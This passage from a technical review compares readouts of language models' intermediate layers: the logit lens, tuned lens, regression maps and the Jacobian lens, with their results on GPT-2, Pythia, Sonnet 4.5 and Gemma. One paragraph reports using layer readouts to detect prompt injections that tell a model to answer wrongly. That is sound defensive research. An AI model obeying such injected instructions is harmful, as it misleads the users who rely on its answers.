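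Training the translators takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 66 million in total, and could fit all the translators for a model in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They also tried learning a new unembedding for each layer, which for Pythia 12B would require roughly 260 million parameters per layer, compared with 26 million for a translator's matrix. The new unembeddings needed considerably more training and often ended up with worse perplexity.

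### Fitting the final state instead

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar correction at about the same time. Their map has a matrix but no constant, and they fitted it by linear regression to the final state itself. For each layer they chose the matrix A that minimises

sum over examples of ‖ A h(l) − h(L) ‖²

Fitting A required only 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. A h(l) was then put through the usual output step to check how often its top word matched the final layer's.

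In the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression maps beat the logit lens on this measure by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to layer 44. In early layers, they predicted the final layer's top word 28% to 45% of the time. The gain was larger in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Its uncorrected readouts were almost never right in the first ten layers, while the corrected ones were right 8% or more of the time. For a blank after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", the uncorrected readout at layer 12 of 24 ranked "cyclist" and "emergencies" highest. The corrected one ranked "2009" and "2008" highest, and the final layer's top word was "september". When the team judged top-five lists for 50 sentences by hand, 85.4% of the corrected words fitted the sentence grammatically, compared with 52.8% of the uncorrected ones.

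The maps also worked on text they had not been fitted to. Swapping maps between Wikipedia and news sentences reduced GPT-2's precision by 5.5% to 8% and barely affected BERT's. The correction had a modest benefit for stopping early to save time. At 95% agreement with the full model, a 24-layer GPT-2 could skip an average of 3.3 layers with the correction and 1.4 without it.

A correction fitted to match the final state can give different probabilities from one fitted to match the final probabilities. Suppose an early state leads to a final state of (4, 0) 60% of the time and (−4, 0) otherwise. The final layer gives A a probability of 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, which averages to 56%. Regression predicts the average final state, (0.8, 0). Normalisation removes the difference in length between this vector and (4, 0), so the readout gives A 80%. Training on KL divergence would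 move the readout towards 56%. A regression map can therefore find the right word and still be badly overconfident, and measures based on the top word would not show it.

Squared error may have other drawbacks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used it to fit translators for six models and found that answers to simple tasks became slightly harder to read in four of them. The decline was greatest in the layers that needed the largest corrections. The paper attributes this to squared error favouring the directions in which final states vary most, which mainly carry syntax and position. But an exact regression fits each direction of the final state separately, with no trade-off between them, so this explanation works only if the fitting was constrained or stopped before reaching the exact solution.

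Belrose and colleagues and Yom Din and colleagues both left a direct comparison of their methods to future work.

### How much the readouts improve

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens in 2023 on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, all small or old by current standards. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every family. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it also had much less marginal bias, and it gave sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens gave none. On BLOOM 560M it helped whether or not the readout kept the network's last layer, so it repairs something that keeping the last layer does not.

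On Pythia, results with the fitted correction varied less between separately trained models than results with the logit lens. Some of the differences the logit lens showed between models therefore came from how well its readout happened to suit each one.

A translator can remain useful after its model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues took translators fitted to LLaMA 13B and applied them to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On ordinary text, the LLaMA translators' KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of translators fitted to Vicuna, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning had evidently changed little about how the states encode a prediction. A translator fitted to one layer also usually works on neighbouring layers of the same model.

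*Darkness Visible* reports more recent measurements from a 12-layer model. The tuned lens raises the share of top predictions that are correct from 3.0% to 9.0% after the first layer, from 10.8% to 19.0% after the seventh, and from 34.4% to 37.3% after the eleventh. The final layer's accuracy is 39.0%. The correction triples the accuracy of the first layer's readout but closes only a sixth of its gap to the final layer. After the eleventh layer, the gain is smaller but closes nearly two thirds of the remaining gap.

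The correction also doesn't make predictions settle smoothly across layers. Fedzechkina and colleagues followed the 2023 recipe on three models that answer questions about images, and tracked the corrected probability of "yes" when the question was whether some object is in the picture. This probability still fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers, and the answer flipped between layers more often when the image was noisier or the object less prominent. Because the flips depend on the image, a fixed error in the readout can't explain all of them.

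In some settings the tuned lens does not improve on the logit lens. *LatentLens* compared readouts at the positions where language models receive image patches. The tuned lens gave interpretable words more often than the logit lens for one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points, and less often for the other three. In one model it helped in early layers, but from layer 24 onwards the share of interpretable positions was 31 to 44 percentage points lower than with the logit lens. The translator learns to match the model's next-token prediction, which does not require naming what an image patch contains.

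A corrected readout can also make random weights look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues decoded directions from the weight matrices of a small Pythia model and scored how similar in meaning the top words were. One set of attention weights scored 0.116 with the logit lens and 0.167 with the tuned lens. Randomly shuffled weights scored 0.070 and 0.116, so random directions looked as coherent under the tuned lens as real ones did under the logit lens. Across eight such comparisons, the tuned lens widened the gap between real and shuffled weights in five and narrowed it in three. Judging a corrected readout by how coherent its words look therefore requires a random baseline for the same lens.

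### Does the lens rely on what the model relies on?

Training rewards the translator for matching the final output, whatever information in the state it uses to do so. Suppose an early state records a text's topic, and the topic usually predicts the final output, but the later layers compute that output from something else. The translator could match the output well by reading the topic, although the model does not use the topic to produce it. Belrose and colleagues designed two tests in which they change the state and observe the effects.

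The first test, causal basis extraction, needs a way to erase a direction v, a vector of length 1. The team replaced a state's component along v with the average component over a large sample:

erased state = h + [ (average of h − h) · v ] v

Replacing a component with its average, instead of zero, removes only what differs between texts. The average was used because a network may depend on a component that never changes, as LLaMA2-7B does on its massive activations.

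The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after erasing v. An optimiser searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then repeatedly searches for the most influential direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The team then erased each of these directions from the model's own states at that layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

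At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two sets of influences had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, so ranking the directions by their effect on the lens gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their effect on the model. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The topic example would have produced such a direction if the model made no other use of the topic. Some directions that barely affected the lens did affect the model, and erasing even the least important direction changed the model's output by more than 0.002 bits.

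The rank correlation of 0.89 could also arise partly because states vary far more along some directions than others. Erasing a direction with more variation changes the state more, which would disturb almost any readout, including one with no special relation to the model's prediction. Repeating the test with an arbitrary readout would show how much of the correlation comes from this effect.

The first test also compares only the size of the effects. Erasing a direction might shift the lens's prediction towards "dog" and the model's towards "cat", and the two effects could still be the same size. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, therefore compares which words gain and lose probability.

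For each layer of Pythia 160M, the team took the ten directions most important to the lens. At one token position, they replaced the state's components along those directions with the components from a different, randomly chosen text. Using values from a real text keeps the altered state fairly close to what the model normally encounters. The change in the lens's log-probabilities is the stimulus, and the change in the model's final log-probabilities is the response. Write s(v) and r(v) for these changes for word v, each measured relative to its weighted average over all words, with the model's original probabilities w(v) as weights. Then

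alignment = sum of w(v) s(v) r(v) / √[ sum of w(v) s(v)² × sum of w(v) r(v)² ]

This is a weighted correlation between the two sets of changes. It equals 1 if the lens and the model shift in the same proportions and −1 if they shift in opposite ones. The weights keep tens of thousands of improbable words from dominating the result.

Average alignment rose with depth, which is unsurprising because the lens skips less of the model's computation at later layers. At every layer, alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This difference is more informative, but each lens was tested on its own ten directions, so the two scores do not measure responses to the same changes.

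Together, the tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens works mainly through cues that the model does not use, at least in these two small models. They do not establish that the model forms the lens's prediction at that layer. A state could contain information that later layers combine into an answer, and a lens that imitates the final output well would respond to changes in that information much as the model does. The tests can also miss things the model uses, because the search starts from what affects the lens's output. Barez and colleagues describe the tuned lens as a tool for finding what a model is likely to predict, which may differ from what it is computing at that layer. They also report evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps of a computation more than the logit lens does, which is a natural result of training the lens at every layer to give the final answer.

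### Conclusions that change with the readout

Researchers can use intermediate readouts to measure how difficult an example is for a model. Belrose and colleagues defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. They compared it with a measure that uses no intermediate readout, the training step after which the model's final-layer prediction for that example stops changing. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that predictions for examples learned late in training also tend to settle in later layers.

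The team had 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B from different points in training. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two measures on 11 multiple-choice tasks, including these:

| Task | What the model must decide | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | −0.340 | 0.585 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | −0.099 | 0.409 |
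| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.292 | 0.555 |
| SciQ | The answer to a science question | 0.505 | 0.530 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fills a blank | 0.537 | 0.517 |
| MNLI | How two sentences are logically related | 0.435 | 0.395 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.347 | 0.156 |

On QQP, the logit lens shows that predictions for examples learned late in training settle in early layers. The tuned lens reverses this result, showing that they settle in late layers, as in image classifiers. This is probably because the logit lens's top answer can change when the state merely becomes more readable, so its prediction depth partly reflects where the mismatch ends.

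The correction does not always help. The tuned lens has the higher correlation on eight of the 11 tasks, but the logit lens does better on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. The difference is small on MNLI and WinoGrande, but not on RTE. The tuned lens's correlations are all positive, which makes its results more consistent overall.

Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of readouts to detect prompt injections, instructions hidden in a prompt that tell the model to give a wrong answer. They fitted standard outlier detectors to the answer probabilities at each layer on normal prompts, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens raised one detector's score from 0.61 to 1.00 on a set of yes/no questions and from 0.68 to 1.00 on QNLI, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.64 on SciQ. A method that used the middle layer's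 states directly, without any word probabilities, was perfect on six of the nine tasks. The states therefore contained evidence of an attack, which the logit lens had obscured on several tasks.

### Conclusions that survive the correction

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models respond to misleading examples. They gave each model a classification task preceded by up to 40 worked examples. The labels in a prompt were either all right or all wrong in a consistent way, with each class carrying another class's label. The models tended to copy the error, and the researchers used the logit lens to look for where in the network this happened.

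In early layers, the readouts were about equally accurate whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy fell if the labels were wrong, which Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. Across 14 tasks, reading GPT-J at layer 16 instead of running the whole model raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% on prompts with wrong labels, and lowered it from 65.5% to 64.0% on prompts with right ones.

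A biased readout is unlikely to explain this pattern, for two reasons. First, for tasks with two classes, the team counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the dataset. This cancels any constant preference for one label, which is the kind of error that marginal bias measures. Second, removing only the late attention heads gave 47.6% accuracy with wrong labels, almost the same as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the late attention heads, which can copy labels from earlier in the prompt.

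The logit lens worked too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo for this analysis. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. On a task about sentence meaning, accuracy with wrong labels peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Here the correction extended the original conclusion to more models.

More recently, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found little difference between the two lenses. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, they asked whether an explanation of one model's behaviour also holds for another. They removed one sentence at a time from a passage, measured how much the log-odds of "true" against "false" changed at each layer, and computed the squared correlation between these changes in different models. Under the logit lens, the squared correlation stayed below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the network's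 depth and reached about 0.40 at the end. Replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses fitted to the same kind of question did not significantly change the results.

The team calls this check exploratory. It covered 100 prompts and a sparse set of depths, with one training run per lens and amounts of training that varied by model. There is also good reason to expect a small effect, because adding a constant to every state at a layer shifts the log-odds before and after the removal by similar amounts, and most of the shift cancels in the difference. A correlation also ignores any overall change of scale. If the early correction is mostly a constant, it would have little effect on this analysis. Prediction depth is much more sensitive to a constant, because it depends on which answer ranks first at each layer, which a constant can change.

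For some purposes the uncorrected readout, the logit lens, is the better choice. Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to push a model's output in some direction, and its effect depends heavily on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) chose layers in Gemma-2-2B by how well each lens could read the relevant answer at that layer. Choosing with the logit lens gave the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while choosing with the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens was three layers too early, and steering there achieved 8% of the best possible effect.

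According to the study, the model's own normalisation and unembedding act on the added vector, with no translator in between. For analogies and arithmetic, the best layers were within three layers of the end, where little else could transform the vector. A vector that a translator can decode may have no effect if the model has no equivalent step left to run.

A fitted correction can still understate contributions made much earlier in the network. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores attention heads by how strongly their output points towards the answer, with or without a tuned-lens matrix. Either way, a head gets a low score if its output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has processed it.

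## Is the early failure a change of coordinates or missing information?

Even with a fitted correction, early readouts stay far from the final output. Either the early state already contains the information a better readout would need, along directions that the unembedding does not decode, or the network has not yet added that information to the state.

These explanations make different predictions. If the coordinates have changed, a simple map should recover content that varies from text to text, and editing the state along that map's directions should change the model's answer to match. If the information is missing, no readout of the state should do much better than a guess based on word frequencies and the current word. Replacing the state with one from another text should also leave the answer unchanged, because later layers add the information the answer depends on.

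The tuned lens alone can't show whether early readouts fail because the coordinates change or because information is missing. In either case, when it can't extract anything from a layer that helps predict the final output, its prediction defaults to a good average. A newer readout computes its map from the model's own derivatives.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this readout and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose we nudge one coordinate of the state at layer l. The remaining layers carry the nudge forward, and the final state changes slightly, both at the same token position and, through attention, at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that lists these changes, with a row for each final coordinate and a column for each early one. The lens uses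 an average Jacobian for each layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token position t. The average runs over many prompts, over all positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The readout then works like the others:

Jacobian lens at layer l = Norm[ J(l) h(l) ] U

Setting J(l) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Jacobians over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's usual effect with effects specific to that context, and averaging is meant to keep only the usual effect. Their default version for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the published code differs slightly from the formula. It sums over the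 later positions t′ instead of averaging, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where states have unusual statistics.

The toy networks from earlier show that the Jacobian lens can correct for a rotation but not for an added constant. When the later layers rotate the state by R, the Jacobian is R, so the lens maps (4, 1) to (−1, 4) and correctly predicts B. When the later layers instead add (0, 3) to every state, the Jacobian is the identity, because adding a constant doesn't change how the output responds to small changes in the state. The lens then predicts A for (3, 1), as the logit lens does, although the network predicts B.

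It also loses effects that change sign from text to text. Suppose the state has two more coordinates, b and c, and a later layer adds b·c to the logit for B. Nudging b changes that logit by c times the nudge. If c is 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half, the average effect is zero, so the effect does not appear in J(l).

The Jacobian lens ranks words by how much the state generally disposes the model to say them, now or later in the text, rather than by how likely they are to come next. On a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, its top word in Sonnet 4.5 changed across the layers from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since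 the directions that best predict the output need not be the ones the model computes with.

### A correction that ignores the text

The most direct evidence on what the tuned lens corrects comes from layers 0 to 33 of Sonnet 4.5, roughly the first third of the network. For every word in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions in the state that raise its score under the logit lens and under the tuned lens. The cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.9, yet the lenses gave very different word probabilities. Removing the tuned lens's constant term reduced the KL divergence between the two readouts to nearly zero.

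The fitted matrix therefore contributed almost nothing at these depths. All of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from a vector that is the same for every text, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens was not using its input.

For example, suppose two early states have opposite weak preferences, (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). The logit lens gives B a probability of 29% for the first and 71% for the second. Adding the constant (0, 3) changes these to 78% and 80%, so the readout barely depends on the text. The text would have more effect if the constant were smaller relative to the states. The finding therefore shows only that the improvement doesn't depend on the text, not that the whole readout is independent of it.

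An improvement of this kind can be very large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, always predicting the same average distribution would remove all 4 to 5 bits of marginal bias. A large drop in KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that a lens has decoded anything.

A matrix near the identity does not prove that there was nothing to decode, because training could leave it there even if a better matrix exists. The matrix usually starts as the identity, and weight decay may pull it back. Training fits the constant quickly, because errors such as too little probability for "the" push it the same way at every position. It adjusts the matrix only in response to errors that vary with the state. If those errors are small or involve directions with little variance, a short training run could leave the matrix close to where it started.

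Earlier results suggest this is a real possibility. Lopardo and colleagues' tuned lens for GPT-Neo-2.7B performed so poorly at the network's input that its training had clearly fallen short. Yom Din and colleagues fitted their maps by regression, which avoids this problem. In GPT-2's early layers, these maps matched the model's final top word far too often to have ignored the input. The constant-only result may not hold for GPT-2, or it may depend on the fitting method. Fitting maps for Sonnet 4.5's early layers by regression, or starting the training from a different matrix, would help separate these possibilities.

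### Common words as first guesses

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* argues that early layers are missing information, based on the words that early readouts rank first. It applies the tuned lens to Wikipedia text and reports that more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top guesses after the first layer are among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with only 33% of its final guesses. By the final layer, about 80% of these common early guesses have changed, as have almost all first-layer guesses outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Llama 3 8B shows a similar pattern.

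According to the paper, the first layers have gathered little context and can't yet use facts stored in the middle layers, so the model initially predicts from word frequencies and refines the prediction in later layers.

But the tuned lens's early guesses depend as much on the lens as on the model. The logit lens usually guesses rarer words from the same model's early layers, so the tuned lens's translator is what shifts the guesses toward common words. It would do this wherever it failed to decode a state. An early state full of information in a form that an affine map can't use would therefore produce the same common words as a state with no information.

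The first-layer guesses also seem to depend at least partly on the text. About 20% of the common first-layer guesses match the final one. Guesses that ignored the text could match this often only if a single token made up at least 20% of all final guesses, leaving at most 13% for the other nine common tokens combined. No English token dominates to that extent. The readout probably uses the current word, which the first layer has. For example, "of" is a better guess than "the" after "one".

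### Why the Jacobian lens is also noisy near the input

If the early state only uses different coordinates, a lens that corrects for them should work there. The Jacobian lens fails in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its top words almost never include the model's next token, and its scores are distributed much like random numbers. The directions it assigns to different words collapse into a small part of the space.

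Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. The lens may break down this far from the output and miss content that is there, or the early state may contain nothing that is at once linearly readable, relevant to the model's behaviour and expressible in words. They leave the question open, but describe an experiment which suggests that something in the model changes at about this depth.

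In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country's name, they replaced the name's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and tracked, without using any lens, where the state lay between those produced by the two unmixed embeddings. In early layers the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 onwards it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them. The Jacobian readouts also begin to make sense at about layer 38.

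The experiment supports the view that the transition is real, but not that the early state is empty. A state that follows the mixture smoothly must contain the country's identity, and when the name was unambiguous, the Jacobian lens itself ranked it highly after only a few layers. The early layers seem to lack an interpretation of the word in its context.

The lens breaks down over many layers because an average Jacobian is informative only where the Jacobians of individual prompts agree, as Wang and Reid (2026) explain in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They agree over a few layers, but over dozens of layers the effect of a small change depends on the prompt, and the differing effects cancel, as in the b·c example. In Qwen3.6-27B, a map across 39 layers predicted the model's top word only 2% of the time. It still carried the concept "Italy" for a prompt about the currency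 of "the country shaped like a boot", which never names Italy. A few directions can have consistent effects across prompts and so remain after averaging, even when most don't.

Wang and Reid's clearest case is Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. A Jacobian lens aimed at the model's final state returned only punctuation throughout the first three runs. When they fitted a separate lens aimed at the end of each run, they found meaningful content from the second run onwards, which the first lens had failed to show. A noisy readout alone is therefore not evidence of missing information. This doesn't prove that Sonnet 4.5's early layers contain anything similar, because Ouro's training makes the state directly readable at the end of every run, which disrupts maps that cross those points.

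### Concepts that the logit lens finds late

After the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the evidence favours a change of coordinates over missing information. In the example about Mars, the logit lens tracked "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, where the Jacobian lens already produced relevant words.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared among a lens's top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and substantial on others, including misspelled words and rhyme planning. These scores measure whether a lens finds the concept at any layer, so the Mars example is better evidence about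 depth.

On two-step questions, removing an intermediate concept's Jacobian direction from the state changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping two concepts along their Jacobian directions also produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept more often than swapping them along the other directions.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares the Jacobian lens and the logit lens by layer in Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. It uses questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. At the city's token, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. For cities outside the United States, the country appeared at layer 15 with the Jacobian lens and at layer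 24 with the logit lens.

Zahedi and colleagues then swapped one country for another along the Jacobian directions at the city's token. At layer 18, six layers before the logit lens typically showed the country, this swap produced the new country's capital for 98% of pairs. The same kind of swap with logit-lens directions reached 25%. The model was evidently using a representation of the country that the unembedding could not yet decode, as a change of coordinates predicts.

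The later layers don't necessarily rotate the whole state. The team also tried to force a particular answer by adding a vector to the state at the last token. A vector along the word's unembedding direction made that word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. If the network kept rotating its state, a direction added at layer 7 would no longer point at the same word by layer 34. The direction evidently survived here, although the added vector was as long as the state itself and may have overwhelmed everything else. The skip connection seems to preserve output directions from early on, while the network keeps some concepts in other directions until the late layers.

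The two kinds of direction are nearly unrelated in early layers, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20. The Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens, where the skip connection does not carry the state directly, so part of this gap is not due to coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main results still held when they restricted the lens to effects at the same position.

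### A test with pictures

Image input offers a cleaner test because researchers can check beforehand that the information is there. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* connects an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters, through a small trained adapter. The adapter turns each image patch into a vector and feeds it to the model in place of a word embedding.

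A linear classifier applied to these vectors already separated object patches from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The language model's 78 layers together raised this score by at most 0.03. However, the vectors did not resemble word embeddings. Their average cosine similarity with the closest word embedding was 0.059, about the same as for random vectors.

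The test used six pictures of dogs and six of cats. It measured how often "dog" beat "cat" on the dogs' patches, minus how often it did so on the cats' patches. A lens that favors "dog" equally on both animals would score zero. From the first layer onwards, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats. The logit lens was weak and erratic until about layer 50, and its score fell to zero around layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43. Until about layer 45, it favored "dog" even on the cats' patches.

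Missing information can't explain the logit lens's failure here, but a constant offset still could. If every state contained the same offset favouring "dog", the word would win on all patches and hide a real difference between the animals, which fitting a constant could reveal. Editing the state gives better evidence that the directions themselves differ. Adding the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the patches of a dog picture raised the score for "cat" above that for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 trials. Adding the unembedding direction for "cat" at the same strength did so in at most one trial.

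The result doesn't generalise to every model. In three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, connected to the same encoder, the Jacobian lens found no comparable signal in early layers, and the logit lens worked better late in the network. The same edits changed the answer on at most one of 12 pictures. These models still identified the animals correctly, so the information must have reached them in a form neither lens could read early on. They differ from GLM-5.2 in family, training and size, so it is unclear which difference matters.

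Image patches are also a special case, because they come from an encoder that has already recognised much of what is in the image, whereas a word's embedding contains only the word. The test shows that the logit lens can miss information that is present from the start, but it is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary text model has computed by its first few layers.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

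In 2026, a self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models, measuring how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. In the smaller model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 to estimate the Jacobians made no real difference.

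The GPT-2 test is a poor test of the lens because it measures next-word prediction. Through most of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens also predicts the next word less well than the logit lens, but it recovers intermediate concepts better. Wang and Reid argue for similar reasons that agreement with the final output can't be used to judge whether a lens is usable. Their map that carried "Italy" across 39 layers would have failed the GPT-2 test.

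A lens can also score better on this metric by favouring common words. Both lenses add the constant from GPT-2's final LayerNorm, and in the smallest model this constant strongly favours common words. Removing it worsened the logit lens's typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of the lens's apparent success there did not depend on the text. The Jacobian lens's rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the logit lens still did better.

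A second test used the next five tokens instead of one, which is closer to what the Jacobian lens is for, and the lens did worse again. But most upcoming tokens are common words too, and the concepts that the lens recovers in larger models may never appear in the text. The experiment did not test intermediate concepts. It is still unclear whether the Jacobian lens has any advantage in GPT-2, where the logit lens works unusually well.

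### Revised lenses and the first few layers

Several 2026 revisions of the original lens try to reduce the noise in the average Jacobian. If they succeed in early layers, that would support the view that those layers contain information the original lens misses.

The R-lens, which Blank and colleagues present in the post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changes how derivatives pass backwards through each layer. For example, normalisation divides the state by its size, and the R-lens treats that size as fixed, whereas the ordinary derivative includes the effect of a nudge on it. The R-lens makes similar simplifications in the MLPs, so that errors build up less over many layers. The model's computation stays the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens may bring out different directions, especially in early layers, but uses the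 same states and output space.

The R-lens can recover relevant words at earlier layers than the Jacobian lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. In a question about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at the word "Jordan" at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens did not recover it at any layer. The advantage grew with model size, and the smallest models tested showed none.

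Blank and colleagues say their results clearly refute the idea that early layers contain nothing for such a lens to find. They also removed the directions for intermediate concepts from the state on 30 two-step questions. Removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing Jacobian or logit-lens directions in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller models when the team edited only the first half of the layers.

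The results refute that idea as Gurnee and colleagues phrased it, since the early states contain something linearly readable that affects the answer. But they don't show that the model has already worked out "Japan" by layer 2. The state at "sushi" identifies the word "sushi". Suppose a later MLP adds the direction for "Japan" whenever the direction for "sushi" is present. The derivative through that MLP turns "sushi" into "Japan", so the lens will show "Japan" at layer 2 even if the model only looks it up at layer 15. Removing the direction at layer 2 would damage the answer too, because the later lookup would lose its input.

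A lens built from derivatives thus includes some of the later layers' computation, as long as that computation is roughly linear. This makes early recovery weaker evidence for a change of coordinates. The objection applies most strongly to facts that follow from a single word, such as "Japan" from "sushi", and to some extent to "Texas" from "Dallas". In Gemma-3-4B, though, the city's name is available from the start, while the state becomes readable only around layer 7 and the country around layer 15. If the lens were doing the whole lookup, we might expect both to appear sooner, although extra noise in the earliest Jacobians could also delay them.

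Other revisions filter what goes into the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobians' size, and proposes discarding the rest as noise. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the states at each layer into eight groups and averages the Jacobians within each. It then combines the eight averages using weights that can be negative, and uses the same kind of backward pass as the R-lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that the weights are chosen so that the lens shows the intermediate step on questions where researchers already know it. This makes the lens more useful but weaker as evidence about what a state contains, because part of its success comes from being fitted to find such steps.

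When the same paper used the original Jacobian lens to interpret changes in a model's weights, the same unrelated words rose to the top at many layers. This problem is therefore not unique to the logit lens. The J++-lens, which gives a cleaner estimate, avoided the problem.

Even a cleaner average may miss words whose effects depend on context. In Gemma-3-4B, the Jacobian lens ranked country names first or second at their own tokens from layer 1. For words in tests of antonyms and translation, the typical rank at layer 4 was about 200, and words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. Zahedi and colleagues confirmed that the information was there by copying in the whole state from a prompt with a different word. The answer changed to match that word in 80% to 88% of cases. They suggest that a word like "flat", with 24 senses, has no consistent effect until the context selects a sense, at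 around layer 16.

### Missing at one position, present at another

Copying whole states avoids having to decode them. If replacing the state at some position changes the answer, that state contains something the answer depends on, however it is encoded. If replacing it has no effect, the answer does not yet depend on what differs between the original state and its replacement.

Zahedi and colleagues copied states from a question about Oakland into the one about Dallas. Copying the state at the city's token changed the answer at every layer up to 24 but at none after that. Copying the state at the last token, where the model gives its answer, changed the answer only from layer 25 onwards. Attention evidently moves the decisive information from the city's token to the last token at about that depth.

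*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports a similar experiment on Pythia-6.9B. The team took the state at the answer position while the model judged whether a review was positive or negative, and copied it into a run on a multiple-choice exam question. When they copied the state in early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they copied it in later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The early state at that position therefore did not yet determine even the kind of answer the model would give. This result is stronger evidence for missing information than the common words in the early readouts, because it doesn't depend on the tuned lens.

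Early readouts at the last token of such questions therefore fail mainly because the answer has not arrived there, so no change of coordinates could recover it. At the token "Dallas", however, the logit lens misses information that is already present. The Jacobian lens can read the state's name there about 15 layers before the logit lens can. The model uses that information by layer 21, as shown by swapping "Texas" for another state at that layer, which makes the model give the new state's capital for 92% of pairs.

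## How does the mismatch shrink through the network?

The mismatch has to disappear by the last layer, because the logit lens there is the model's own output. Some measures show states drifting slowly towards their final form over the whole depth of the network. Others show little progress until the last quarter or so, and then a great deal. They disagree partly because they compare different things:

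| Measure | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
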